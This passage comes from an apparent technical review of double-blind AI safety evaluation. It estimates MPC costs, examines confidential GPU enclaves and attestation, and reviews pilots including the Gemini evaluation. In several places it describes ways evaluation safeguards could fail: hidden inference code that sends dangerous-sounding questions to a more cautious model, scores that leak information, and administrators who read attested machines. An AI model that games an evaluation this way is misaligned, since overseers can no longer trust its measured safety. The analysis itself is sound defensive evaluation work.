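The SIGMA row is the best supported, because SIGMA reports results for several model sizes. When the reviewers fitted the curve to three smaller models and used it to predict the 13-billion-weight one, the predictions were within 7.7% for time, 2.5% for traffic and 5.3% for key size. Still, 115 seconds may be a little low, because time rises more steeply than the fitted curve between the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. Continuing at that slope gives about 140 seconds.

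Where a system had results at only one large size, the reviewers had to assume a scaling exponent. They varied it from 0.8 to 1.2, which changes a tenfold extrapolation by a factor of about 1.6 either way. They also point out that this kind of extrapolation can't account for sudden changes, such as a model outgrowing the available memory. They estimate that private inference at 70 billion weights costs three to five orders of magnitude more than ordinary inference, and the data seem to support that range.

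### Keys, bandwidth and batches

Das and colleagues trace these costs to three limits, one of which is preparation. Moving 1.4 TB of keys over SIGMA's 9.4 Gbps link would take about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the pass that uses them, and every pass needs a new set. Generating the keys is faster. When Ma and colleagues ran SIGMA on a 7-billion-weight model with a 64-token input, it generated 146 GB of keys in 6.4 seconds.

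Bandwidth is another limit. In the systems with published traffic figures, a model with 70 billion weights requires 18 to 58 GB of traffic per token. Sending that much data over a 100 Mbps connection takes 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors are. A lab and an evaluator would probably have to put their machines in the same data centre or rent a very fast line between two data centres.

Third, queries can be batched. Homomorphic encryption packs many numbers into one encrypted block, so NEXUS takes about as long to run 32 queries as one. This is little help to a chat service, where questions arrive one at a time, but an evaluator has the whole test in advance. For a test whose questions each need one pass, the relevant figure is therefore the amortised time per question. At 7.6 minutes each, 500 such questions would take about 63 hours on four GPUs, without a dealer or any keys to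 ship.

### Recent improvements

FuseFSS, the 2026 system from Ma and colleagues, replaces SIGMA's separate protocols for each non-linear function with one common structure. They ran both systems on the same machines and changed nothing else. On BERT and GPT-style models with up to 1.3 billion weights, FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA and its keys were 20% to 24% smaller. On models with 7 and 8 billion weights, which were run on shorter inputs of 16 to 64 tokens, it was only 1.05 to 1.22 times as fast and its keys were 4% to 9% smaller. If the best large-model speedup held at 70 billion weights, it would cut the projected 115 seconds to about 94.

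In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) improved the hybrid approach, mainly by reducing the work of switching between homomorphic encryption and secret shares. They report average latency 1.3 times lower than the best earlier hybrid's, 2.1 times lower than BumbleBee's and 9.8 times lower than the older BOLT's. Their largest model, BERT-large, has roughly 0.3 billion weights and took 5.3 minutes on a local network and 20.6 minutes on a slow long-distance one. They put the overhead at about 30,000 times the readable version.

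EncFormer also replaces some of the model's functions with simpler ones and retrains the model for each task to compensate. Accuracy fell by only 0.65 to 2.5 percentage points on three language tasks. But a safety evaluator would then be testing a different model, and nobody has shown that it has the same dangerous abilities as the original or refuses the same requests.

### Why the speedups don't add up

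There are good reasons not to multiply the published speedups together and conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 1.5 seconds under SIGMA with a 128-token input and 1.6 minutes under EncFormer with a 64-token input. These times aren't directly comparable, because SIGMA depends on a dealer and its time excludes the preparation, while EncFormer's time covers a complete run between two parties.

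Das and colleagues checked for mismatches of this kind across all 1,891 possible pairs of systems in their review. In 395 pairs, both systems ran the same general type of workload. Of these, the reviewers could confirm matching security assumptions, treatment of the model, cost accounting and network in only one. That pair matched because the developers of one system had reimplemented the other, and even those two papers differ on whether to include the user's own preparation in the total time. The reviewers found real cryptographic progress in 49 of the 62 papers, but it was never the only source of the headline speedup.

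Two papers can also give different times for the same system. Zhu and colleagues took their figures for earlier systems from the original papers, including 15.5 minutes for BOLT on BERT-base. When Ma and colleagues ran BOLT on a BERT model themselves, it took between five and six minutes. Using that time, EncFormer would be less than three times as fast as BOLT on BERT-base, instead of about seven times as fast. PUMA's time per token also depends on what one counts. *From Models to Services* gives about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model, while the review uses 164 seconds, which is the time a second token adds after the system has processed the prompt.

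Multiplying speedups together is a mistake even within one system, because each improvement speeds up only part of the work. FuseFSS made the exponentials and division in BERT-base's softmax 4.5 times faster, but the whole softmax became only 2.2 times faster and the whole model 1.4 times faster. The functions that FuseFSS targets took up 56% of SIGMA's running time on this model, so even if they had taken no time, the overall speedup would have been only 2.3 times. FuseFSS estimates that the overall speedup is smaller on slower networks, at about 1.2 times on a typical local network and 1.1 times on a long-distance one.

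Very fast results tend to come from models designed for secure computation. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that won its track of a security competition with predictions in under 10 milliseconds. Its developers redesigned the model to minimize computation on the secret input, used a dealer and assumed public weights. An evaluator can't ask a lab to redesign a frontier model like this, and the lab wants to keep its weights secret.

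### The bill for 500 questions

SIGMA is projected to need 115 seconds, 58 GB of traffic and 1.4 TB of keys for each pass through a 70-billion-weight model. An evaluation with $q$ questions and $n$ passes per question would therefore take $q\times n\times115$ seconds, or $57{,}500\times n$ seconds for 500 questions. Traffic and key size grow in the same proportion.

| | One pass per question | 1,000 generated tokens per question |
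|---|---|---|
| Passes | 500 | 500,000 |
| Online time, one after another | 16 hours | 666 days |
| Traffic | 29 TB | 29 PB |
| Keys | 700 TB | 700 PB |

The first column describes a multiple-choice test. Sixteen hours is no obstacle, but delivering the keys over a 9.4 Gbps link would take about a week. The dealer could start sending them early or ship them on disks.

The second column's figures, for answers of perhaps 700 words each, are probably too high, because SIGMA's published passes process 128 tokens at once. A model writing an answer can store its intermediate results for the earlier tokens and process only the newest one. In Ma and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-weight model, SIGMA's time and key size rose almost linearly between 16 and 64 tokens. Extending that trend down to 1 token and up to 128 suggests that a one-token pass needs about a quarter of the time and a fifth of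 the key size of a 128-token pass. The totals would then be around 170 days and 140 PB, still far too much for a routine test.

Other factors that the example leaves out would raise the cost. Longer prompts cost more, and traffic can grow faster than prompt length. Under SIGMA, GPT-2's traffic rose from 0.9 to 5.7 GB when the input grew from 128 to 512 tokens. The example also doesn't include grading the written answers or protecting against a cheating lab.

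### What more machines can change

The test questions are independent, so the parties can work on many at once. With 500 pairs of machines, one per question, the evaluation would take about 32 hours instead of 666 days. The total traffic and volume of keys would stay the same but would have to move in much less time. Each pair would need about 4 Gbps for its own messages and 97 Gbps for a steady supply of keys.

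Adding machines would do little to shorten the 32 hours. A model generates each token from the ones before it, so the 1,000 passes of 115 seconds must run in sequence. Extra GPUs could speed up the calculations within a pass, but the parties would still have to wait for each other's messages. In SIGMA's run of BERT-large, communication took 28% of the time and moving keys into the GPU's memory took another 50%.

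Batching doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps needed to generate an answer either. NEXUS would need about four hours per step whether the batch held one question or 32, so 1,000-token answers would take more than five months.

Speculative decoding can shorten the sequence, and *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) applies it to private inference. A smaller model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. If the main model accepted five tokens per pass on average, the 32 hours would fall to between six and seven, or a little more because each pass has more tokens to process. However, the drafting model needs the text so far as input. The evaluator could run a public drafting model on its own computer, but it would then see the answers as they are generated and so learn more than the score.

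If a model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a single question would take almost 27 days at 115 seconds per token, and 89 days at the 384 seconds per token projected for a model with 405 billion weights. Extra machines could work on other questions at the same time, but they would not make that answer arrive sooner.

Agent runs, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a task, would take even longer. A run of a million tokens would take more than three and a half years for a model with 70 billion weights. Even if storing intermediate results made each pass four times faster and speculative decoding cut the number of passes by a factor of five, the run would take about two months. The tools would add more delays, because the parties would have to either run each tool on hidden data or reveal the model's commands to whoever operates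 it.

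## Can protected hardware do the same job?

A secure enclave is a part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The lab can send its model and the evaluator its test set into an enclave, where the model runs on readable numbers instead of secret shares, which is much faster than MPC. In Rajore and colleagues' runs of Llama2-7B, an enclave added only about 1% to the time per passage. But both sides have to trust the chip that guards the enclave and the software that runs inside it.

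### Keeping the operator out

Chip makers developed enclaves for customers who run software on someone else's computers. A cloud operator can normally read the memory of any virtual machine it hosts. Trask and colleagues point out that the operator could also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results.

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in RAM, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine in this way.

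Encrypted memory doesn't tell the customer which software is handling the data. For that, the chip provides an attestation, a signed statement of what the enclave is running. The process has five steps:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next one before handing over control. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The layers run from the firmware through the operating system to the application.
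2. The customer sends the enclave a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the nonce and a public key that the enclave created when it started.
4. The customer checks the signature and the nonce, and compares each measurement with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the customer sends its data through a channel encrypted with the enclave's key. Otherwise it sends nothing.

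The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report made when the machine was running the right software. The enclave's public key stops the operator from showing the customer a valid report from one machine and collecting the data on another.

A matching hash is useful only if the customer knows which software it belongs to. Developers can solve this with reproducible builds, which turn the same public source code into exactly the same file every time. The customer can then rebuild the software and calculate the expected hash, or ask someone it trusts to do so. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed, so the customer has to trust Intel or AMD for those. Trask and colleagues note that these layers are the same for every user of the hardware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

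### Extending the protection to a GPU

Large models run on GPUs. NVIDIA said in 2023 that its H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The H100 has its own signing key and produces its own attestation report. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU starts up. Its firmware clears its memory and sets up a hardware firewall. The GPU then establishes an encryption key with the driver software inside the protected virtual machine. Programs can use the GPU only after it passes attestation.

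*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found that attesting a processor and an H200 GPU together took about 1.2 seconds on average. The test ran on one host to avoid network delays and skipped some checks that the software didn't yet support. But an evaluator needs to do this only when the enclave starts, so even a much slower check would hardly matter.

The GPU's own memory is not encrypted. To protect it, NVIDIA relies on the firewall and on the memory being in the same package as the processor, which it considers safe from everyday physical attack tools. NVIDIA doesn't promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Most of the software behind the GPU's confidential mode is closed-source, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the system, so outsiders can't rebuild it to check what code the measurements represent.

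### Protecting two users from each other

All of this protects one customer from an operator, but a double-blind evaluation has two customers who need protection from each other. Encrypted memory can't provide that, because the software inside the enclave works with unencrypted data. If that software sent the questions to the lab, the enclave would still produce a valid attestation report. Attestation identifies the software, but the two sides have to decide for themselves whether it is safe.

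Trask and colleagues use Yao's two millionaires to explain what else is needed. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program that accepts a bank balance from each, announces who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave running this program. Both check the attestation report before sending their balances.

In an evaluation, the lab gives the program the weights, and the evaluator gives it the questions and grading rule. Trask and colleagues manage the exchange with PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. Each side can first upload a mock version of its model or test, so the other can write compatible code without seeing the real one. They then upload the real code and data. PySyft runs the code only after both sides have approved it, and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

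The two sides need to fix the form of the result as strictly as the code. If the enclave releases only the number of correct answers out of 500, the output has 501 possible values and can carry just under nine bits of information. A one-megabyte results file could hold the text of all 500 questions.

Deletion is the easier part. The processor destroys the memory keys when the virtual machine shuts down, so any leftover encrypted data is unreadable, and the GPU's firmware clears the GPU's memory on reset. The party hosting the enclave can shut it down early but has no other special power in this design.

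Meeting that last condition takes care. Schambach and colleagues warn that in Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, an administrator can open a command line inside a virtual machine that has already passed attestation and read its contents. Their system releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed a further attestation, and disables the functions that copy out memory. Trask and colleagues similarly require an operating system with remote login turned off.

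NVIDIA has published a reference design for a similar situation, in which a lab runs a proprietary model on a customer's machines. The lab wants to keep its weights private, and the customer wants to keep its data private. If labs adopt such designs for commercial reasons, much of the engineering for double-blind tests will already exist.

### When the code is secret too

So far, each side has been able to read all the code before approving it. But a lab's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal the model's architecture and the techniques that make it fast. An evaluator's grading code may reveal what the test measures. Most MPC protocols require the lab to disclose the architecture. An enclave could hide it, but then code that the evaluator hasn't read would process the evaluator's questions.

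Trask and colleagues propose an allow-list of functions that hidden code may call. Any program consists of smaller functions, and at some level these are too simple to contain secrets. For example, anyone can look up how PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for AI models, adds two arrays of numbers. The lab therefore shows the evaluator most of its code and blacks out the sensitive parts. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts call only functions on the agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere it could get out. The evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

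The basic argument is sound, since a program made up entirely of functions that can't send data out can't send data out either, but it depends on the list and the checking tool being right. Searching the program's text for forbidden names isn't enough, because frameworks like PyTorch include functions that write files or load other code, and a Python program can choose which function to call while it is running. The two sides could also run the hidden code in a sandbox with no access to the network or the disk, so that a mistake in the list wouldn't be enough to expose the questions.

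A lab's hidden code could also pass information through the result by changing the model's answers so that the final score encodes something about a question. The allow-list would not prevent this, but the limit on the output would restrict how much the lab could learn. If only the evaluator received the score, the lab would learn nothing this way.

More seriously, the allow-list doesn't show that the hidden code runs the model faithfully. Using only permitted arithmetic, a lab could write code that recognises dangerous-sounding questions and passes them to a more cautious model. The questions would stay secret and the code would pass every check, but the score would be wrong. For the blacked-out parts, Trask and colleagues seem to claim too much when they argue that their approach gives each side confidence in the result as well as in its privacy. The evaluator would need separate evidence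 that the code and weights in the enclave are the ones the lab actually uses.

The allow-list can also be hard to apply because labs write their own GPU functions to make their models run faster. In the 2026 test of a Gemini model, replacing these proprietary functions was too much work, and the evaluator accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against a list. A lab could perhaps write a slower version of its inference code from open functions for testing, but it would have to show that this version gives the same answers.

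### How much slower is a confidential GPU?

Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their system at less than 5%, but they didn't measure it and instead cite NVIDIA's 2023 introduction to the H100's confidential mode. NVIDIA wrote there that work on the GPU runs at close to normal speed when there is a lot of computation for each piece of input, but didn't give a percentage. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured the overhead on an H100 running Llama2-7B and found that it stayed below 10% and shrank with longer inputs and larger batches.

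NVIDIA's more recent *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of a model with 397 billion weights on the newer B300. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 1.0% to 7.5%, with losses above 5% in 4 of the 14 settings.

Other measurements vary much more. Some of the most detailed come from people who work at confidential-computing companies: *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026). They have a commercial interest in low numbers, so the high ones they report are easier to believe. The table also includes an eight-GPU test from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma,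 2026) and a single-GPU test from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 to its successor, Blackwell.

| Measured by | GPUs | Model (billions of weights) | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229) | About 3% of throughput; 14% with short answers |
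| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3 (8) | 34–39% of throughput with unmodified software |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 8 H200 | GLM-5.1 (744) | 6.7% more time |
| Verma and Drean | 1 or 8 B300; 8 H200 | Several, including Gemma 4 (31) | From 1% to over 100% more time per token |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Four models (26–35) | 13–28% of throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | 1 H100 | Mistral (7) and Qwen3 (30) | 11.5–20.2% of throughput |
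| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 (8) | 35–63% overhead in throughput |

The software and the number of questions running at once affect the slowdown more than the model's size does. GLM-5.1 had one of the smaller slowdowns, while Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion weights, had one of the larger ones.

### Why the cost is on the link

Protection barely slows computation on the GPU. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data between the central processor (CPU) and the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the CPU encrypts each piece of data and places it in a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. Each message also carries a tag and follows a strict sequence, so the receiver rejects anything an attacker has altered or repeated.

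For large transfers, the speed of this link fell from 55 to 11 GB per second in Yin and Wang's tests. Generating text moves very little data, but it crosses the link often, because the CPU has to tell the GPU what to do at each stage. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12. They therefore estimate the delay for each step, in which the model produces one new token for every question in progress, as

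$$\text{extra time per step}\approx \text{instructions sent}\times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

vLLM, a popular program for running language models, sends about 185 instructions per step, which gives a delay of 2.2 milliseconds. When they tested it with a small model, the time per step rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, close to this estimate. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of instructions on the GPU and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

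Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to a different kind of crossing. In their tests of vLLM, 1,138 small copies to the GPU each took about 1.4 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, which explained almost the entire slowdown. Programs normally save time by making such copies while the GPU does other work, but in confidential mode the copies have to wait for one another. Changing one setting, so that vLLM no longer tried to overlap this work, recovered 57% of the lost speed. The two teams used different models, GPUs and software versions, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so it is hard to say which cause matters more in general. Both teams traced the slowdown to the link and found almost none in the GPU's calculations.

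GPUs that share a model also have to exchange data with each other. Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic, while NVIDIA left it unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. Yet Verma and Drean measured nearly the same delay per small exchange on both, at 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, so encryption can't be the main cause of the delay.

These exchanges reduce performance most while the model reads the question. For Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-weight model, the performance loss fell from 14% with 256-token answers to about 1% with 2,048-token answers. Multiple-choice tests have very short answers, so their loss is likely to be near the high end. The evaluator can run many questions at once to spread the fixed delays over more work, but an agent working through one long task has less opportunity for this. Verma and Drean found that the time per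 token could more than double when few requests were running on software not adapted to confidential mode. Recording the model's internal activations also increases the loss, to about 33% for GLM-5.1.

Even the worst of these overheads is small compared with MPC's. At 30 milliseconds per token, an agent run of a million tokens takes a little over eight hours. If confidential mode doubled that, the run would still take less than 17 hours, while MPC with a 70-billion-weight model is projected to take more than three and a half years.

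### Models too large for one machine

A model with a trillion weights can fit on one machine. At one byte per weight, it takes up 1,000 GB. Eight H100s have only 640 GB of memory between them, but eight B300s have about 2,300 GB, which leaves room for the data the model produces as it runs. Loading the weights would take about an hour and a quarter at the rate Yin and Wang measured with vLLM's default method, which took 287 seconds to load a model of about 63 GB. They reduced the 287 seconds to 8.4 by sending data over several secure channels at once.

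Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit for one protected virtual machine at eight GPUs, so a model with five trillion weights would need at least three of these machines. The lab and the evaluator would have to attest each one separately before sending it anything. The machines would also have to attest one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Otherwise the operator could add an unprotected machine to the group and read its part of the weights and the intermediate results for each question. Trask and colleagues name distributed clusters of this kind as their next step.

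In such a cluster, a network card could not read a GPU's memory directly, as it can in an ordinary data centre. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data must travel from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid describe this detour but did not measure how much it slows data transfer.

The slowdown would depend on how the lab divides the model. If each machine holds a block of consecutive layers, it passes on only one list of numbers per token. A list of 16,000 numbers at two bytes each is 32 KB. The estimated fixed delay for a small transfer between CPU and GPU ranges from 3–6 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's tests to about 330 microseconds in Yin and Wang's. Either is small compared with the tens of milliseconds it takes to generate a token. If the lab instead splits every layer across the machines, they have to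 exchange data at every layer, so the delays add up much faster.

Newer hardware should make this easier. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU or network card exchange encrypted data directly with a protected virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support TDISP, and the machines Asad and Grunseid tested didn't yet have that support. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends confidential computing to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat.

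Larger systems also have more parts that the two sides need to check. On the shared B300 machines that Yin and Wang tested, the software that controls the switches between GPUs runs outside the protected virtual machine. The virtual machine's users can attest each GPU, but they can't verify this software, which routes the traffic between GPUs.

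## What happened when organisations tried it?

Researchers tested a medical model under MPC in 2021. Trials with enclaves followed, first a practice run on public stand-ins in 2024 and then a test of one of Google's proprietary models in 2026. The trials differ mainly in how much of the material was really secret.

| | Medical trial, 2021 | Enclave pilot, 2024 | Gemini evaluations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
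| Model | DenseNet-121, which reads chest X-rays | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Secret weights? | Treated as secret | No | Yes |
| Test material | 1,149 X-rays | Five rows of a biology dataset | Safety prompts from MLCommons and from Singapore |
| Secret test material? | Partly | No | Yes |
| Protection | MPC between two machines | Enclave in Microsoft's cloud | Enclave in Google's cloud |
| Published results | Accuracy, time and traffic | Time | None |

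### Chest X-rays under MPC

Hospitals have a problem much like that of safety evaluators. A hospital wants to test a diagnostic model on its own patients' images before buying it, but it can't freely share those images, and the vendor doesn't want to hand over the model. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021), Soin, Bhatu and colleagues tried to solve this with MPC. The team came from Stanford University, Microsoft Research and CARING, a medical imaging research centre in New Delhi.

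Their model has 7 million weights. It takes a chest X-ray and gives a probability for each of 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They tested it on 668 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, and on 481 that CARING had gathered from six hospitals and imaging centres.

The researchers exported the model to a standard file format, removed the weights and used CrypTFlow2, the compiler in Microsoft's EzPC, to turn the rest into two programs. The vendor's program read the weights on one rented machine, and the hospital's program read an X-ray on another. The programs ran the protocol over a 3 Gbps link, without a dealer or a third organisation. For each experiment, the researchers checked that the hospital's copy of the model, which included the architecture, contained no weights.

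Each X-ray, a 0.3 MB file, took 15 minutes and 60 GB of traffic, while an ordinary run took about 0.3 seconds. Microsoft reports that CARING's images took five days in total and cost less than $100, and that enough machines working in parallel could have finished them in 15 minutes. The link could have carried 60 GB in under three minutes, so the machines, which had four processor cores each, probably limited speed more than bandwidth did. With a dealer's help, SIGMA later needed less than 60 GB of traffic to run a passage through Llama2-7B, which is a thousand times larger than the X-ray model.

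MPC hardly affected the model's accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with a condition than to a random one without it. The average AUROC was 0.89 on CheXpert and 0.90 on CARING's images, with or without MPC. The largest difference for a single condition was for enlarged hearts on CheXpert, where the AUROC was 0.88 without MPC and 0.90 with it.

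A statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of outputs, but it compared only their overall distributions. Since both runs used the same images, the researchers could also have counted how many individual predictions changed. A safety evaluator would want that number, because a model could change many of its answers and still get the same score.

The protocol gave the hospital's side the model's prediction for every image, which reveals more about the model than a single score would. The material was also less secret than in a real test between strangers. Stanford keeps the CheXpert test set private, but anyone could download CARING's images, though not the radiologists' labels. To compare the protected and unprotected runs, the researchers also ran the model on the same images in readable form, so someone in the collaboration had access to both the model and the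 images. The trial is good evidence that MPC can handle a real medical model of this size, but weaker evidence that two organisations that distrust each other would rely on it.

Soin and colleagues argue that MPC could speed up testing even though the computation is slow, because legal agreements for sharing data or models can take weeks or months. They didn't compare the costs of the two approaches. The later enclave trials give some reason to doubt this argument, since participants still needed legal agreements and found them one of the main bottlenecks.

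### A rehearsal with GPT-2

In 2024, OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. The aim was to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, rather than to measure a model's safety. GPT-2, whose weights are public, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

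Anthropic and the institute each set up a small group of servers running PySyft and uploaded its asset along with a mock version. The enclave ran on an AMD processor and an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The participants had to change firewall rules to connect the enclave to the two organisations' servers, and the parties at both ends of each connection had to approve the change.

A researcher then wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions. The code went to both organisations with policies on what data could go in, what could come out and how the run should proceed. Reviewers on each side read and approved the code, and they could check the enclave's attestation themselves. The servers then sent the model and the five rows to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the code, returned the result to the researcher who had started the run, and shut down.

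For a tiny model and five questions, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Preparing and approving the computation took the rest, about 96% of the time.

Neither number is much use for predicting how long a real evaluation would take. The team attributes the 71 seconds mostly to immature software, and a larger model or a longer test would change that figure completely. The 28 minutes don't include the work of getting permission for the pilot inside each organisation, which the team had planned to assess but doesn't give a figure for.

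The participants also found problems. The external researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for a private model. Some participants found the technical detail overwhelming and wanted a simple sign that the result was sound, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

The larger limitation was that a leak of GPT-2 or the five questions would have done no harm, so neither organisation had to decide whether it trusted the enclave with something valuable. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had not reached the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

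Medical researchers were working on a similar problem. In their technical report on the Gemini test, Trask and colleagues point to MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical models on private data while the data stay at the institution that holds them. MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted imaging models inside Confidential Space, the Google Cloud enclave product that the Gemini test used.

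### Gemini and the reserved prompts

Google DeepMind announced the Gemini evaluations on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary "frontier class" model. Google supplied the model and the enclave, and OpenMined supplied the software.

Two evaluators took part. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, using prompts from MLCommons. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from frontier labs, but it accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own prompts.

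The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory, attached to a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. Google's serving software ran inside the enclave and communicated with the other programs over a connection internal to the machine.

AVERI's prompts came from the AILuminate reserve. Google helps to develop the benchmark, so it mattered who had seen them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists several Google employees among the benchmark's contributors, and one of the project's three chairs works at Google. Google could therefore easily have known the hazard categories and the rules for judging answers. But outside data providers wrote the reserve prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and Trask and colleagues report that the prompts were "not shared broadly" with working group members. That is reassuring, but some members may still have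 seen them.

The parties checked the enclave's attestation and approved the code before sending their secrets. Google then streamed the weights into the enclave, and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. Gemini answered the prompts inside the enclave, and the answers left encrypted. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined, and AVERI could not see the weights.

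AVERI received Gemini's answers, whereas the technical report's own diagram shows the enclave sending the evaluator only aggregate metrics. Google gave up little by allowing this, because any customer who sends Gemini a prompt through the API also gets the answer. AVERI also benefited, because its staff could grade the answers on their own computers instead of putting a grading program in the enclave and asking Google to approve it.

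AILuminate normally uses a group of specially trained language models to grade answers, and people check a small share of the results. The benchmark then gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. AVERI used a selection of prompts and had its own staff grade the answers, so its findings probably can't be compared directly with a standard AILuminate grade.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of research and news. The partners published the method but no safety score for the model.

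AVERI did not report how Gemini's results on the reserve prompts compared with its results on AILuminate's practice prompts. If Gemini had refused far more of the harmful requests in the practice set than in the reserve set, that would have suggested that its training had fitted it to familiar prompts. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether hiding the prompts changed the result.

Singapore's evaluation used private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Google couldn't see these prompts or the answers to them either. Trask and colleagues describe the grading only for AVERI's run.

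### Gaps in the Gemini test

The technical report admits three weaknesses, and all of them concern the evaluator's side of the bargain.

AVERI could not inspect some of the code in the enclave. The project had hoped to run Gemini using only layers from open-source libraries, so that the allow-list could cover every hidden part, but that turned out to be too much engineering work. AVERI accepted that some of Google's proprietary functions would run unchecked. It had to hope that the rest of the system would stop those functions from leaking its prompts, or that Google hadn't built them to do so.

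AVERI also couldn't rebuild the operating system that ran in the enclave. Google publishes the source code and the measurements a genuine copy should produce, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without them can produce an identical copy. AVERI could compare the enclave's measurements with the published ones, but it couldn't check for itself that the published ones matched the source code.

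Even that comparison depended on Google, because Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied on the company it wanted to hide its prompts from to confirm that they were safe. The Gemini test was weaker in this respect than the 2024 pilot, where Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the attestation services and neither owned the model or the questions.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true if the system works as they describe, but the technical report supports only the more limited claim that Google couldn't see the prompts unless there was a fault or a hidden function in software that Google controls.

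The more limited claim is still useful, because the enclave makes it much less likely that prompts in a server log will accidentally end up in a training set. The test gave AVERI much weaker protection against a determined effort by Google to read the prompts.

### A small model and a large team

Unlike the 2024 pilot, the Gemini evaluations involved both a confidential model and confidential test prompts. MLCommons and Singapore's institute each risked exposing a private set of prompts. Getting several organisations to agree to this was an achievement in itself.

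Google took a smaller risk because the enclave was in its own cloud, so the weights stayed on infrastructure it already controlled, as they do when customers use the API. A lab would face a much harder decision if a government wanted to run the test in a government data centre, or if the lab had to use a competitor's cloud. The pilot doesn't show how Google would have answered such a request.

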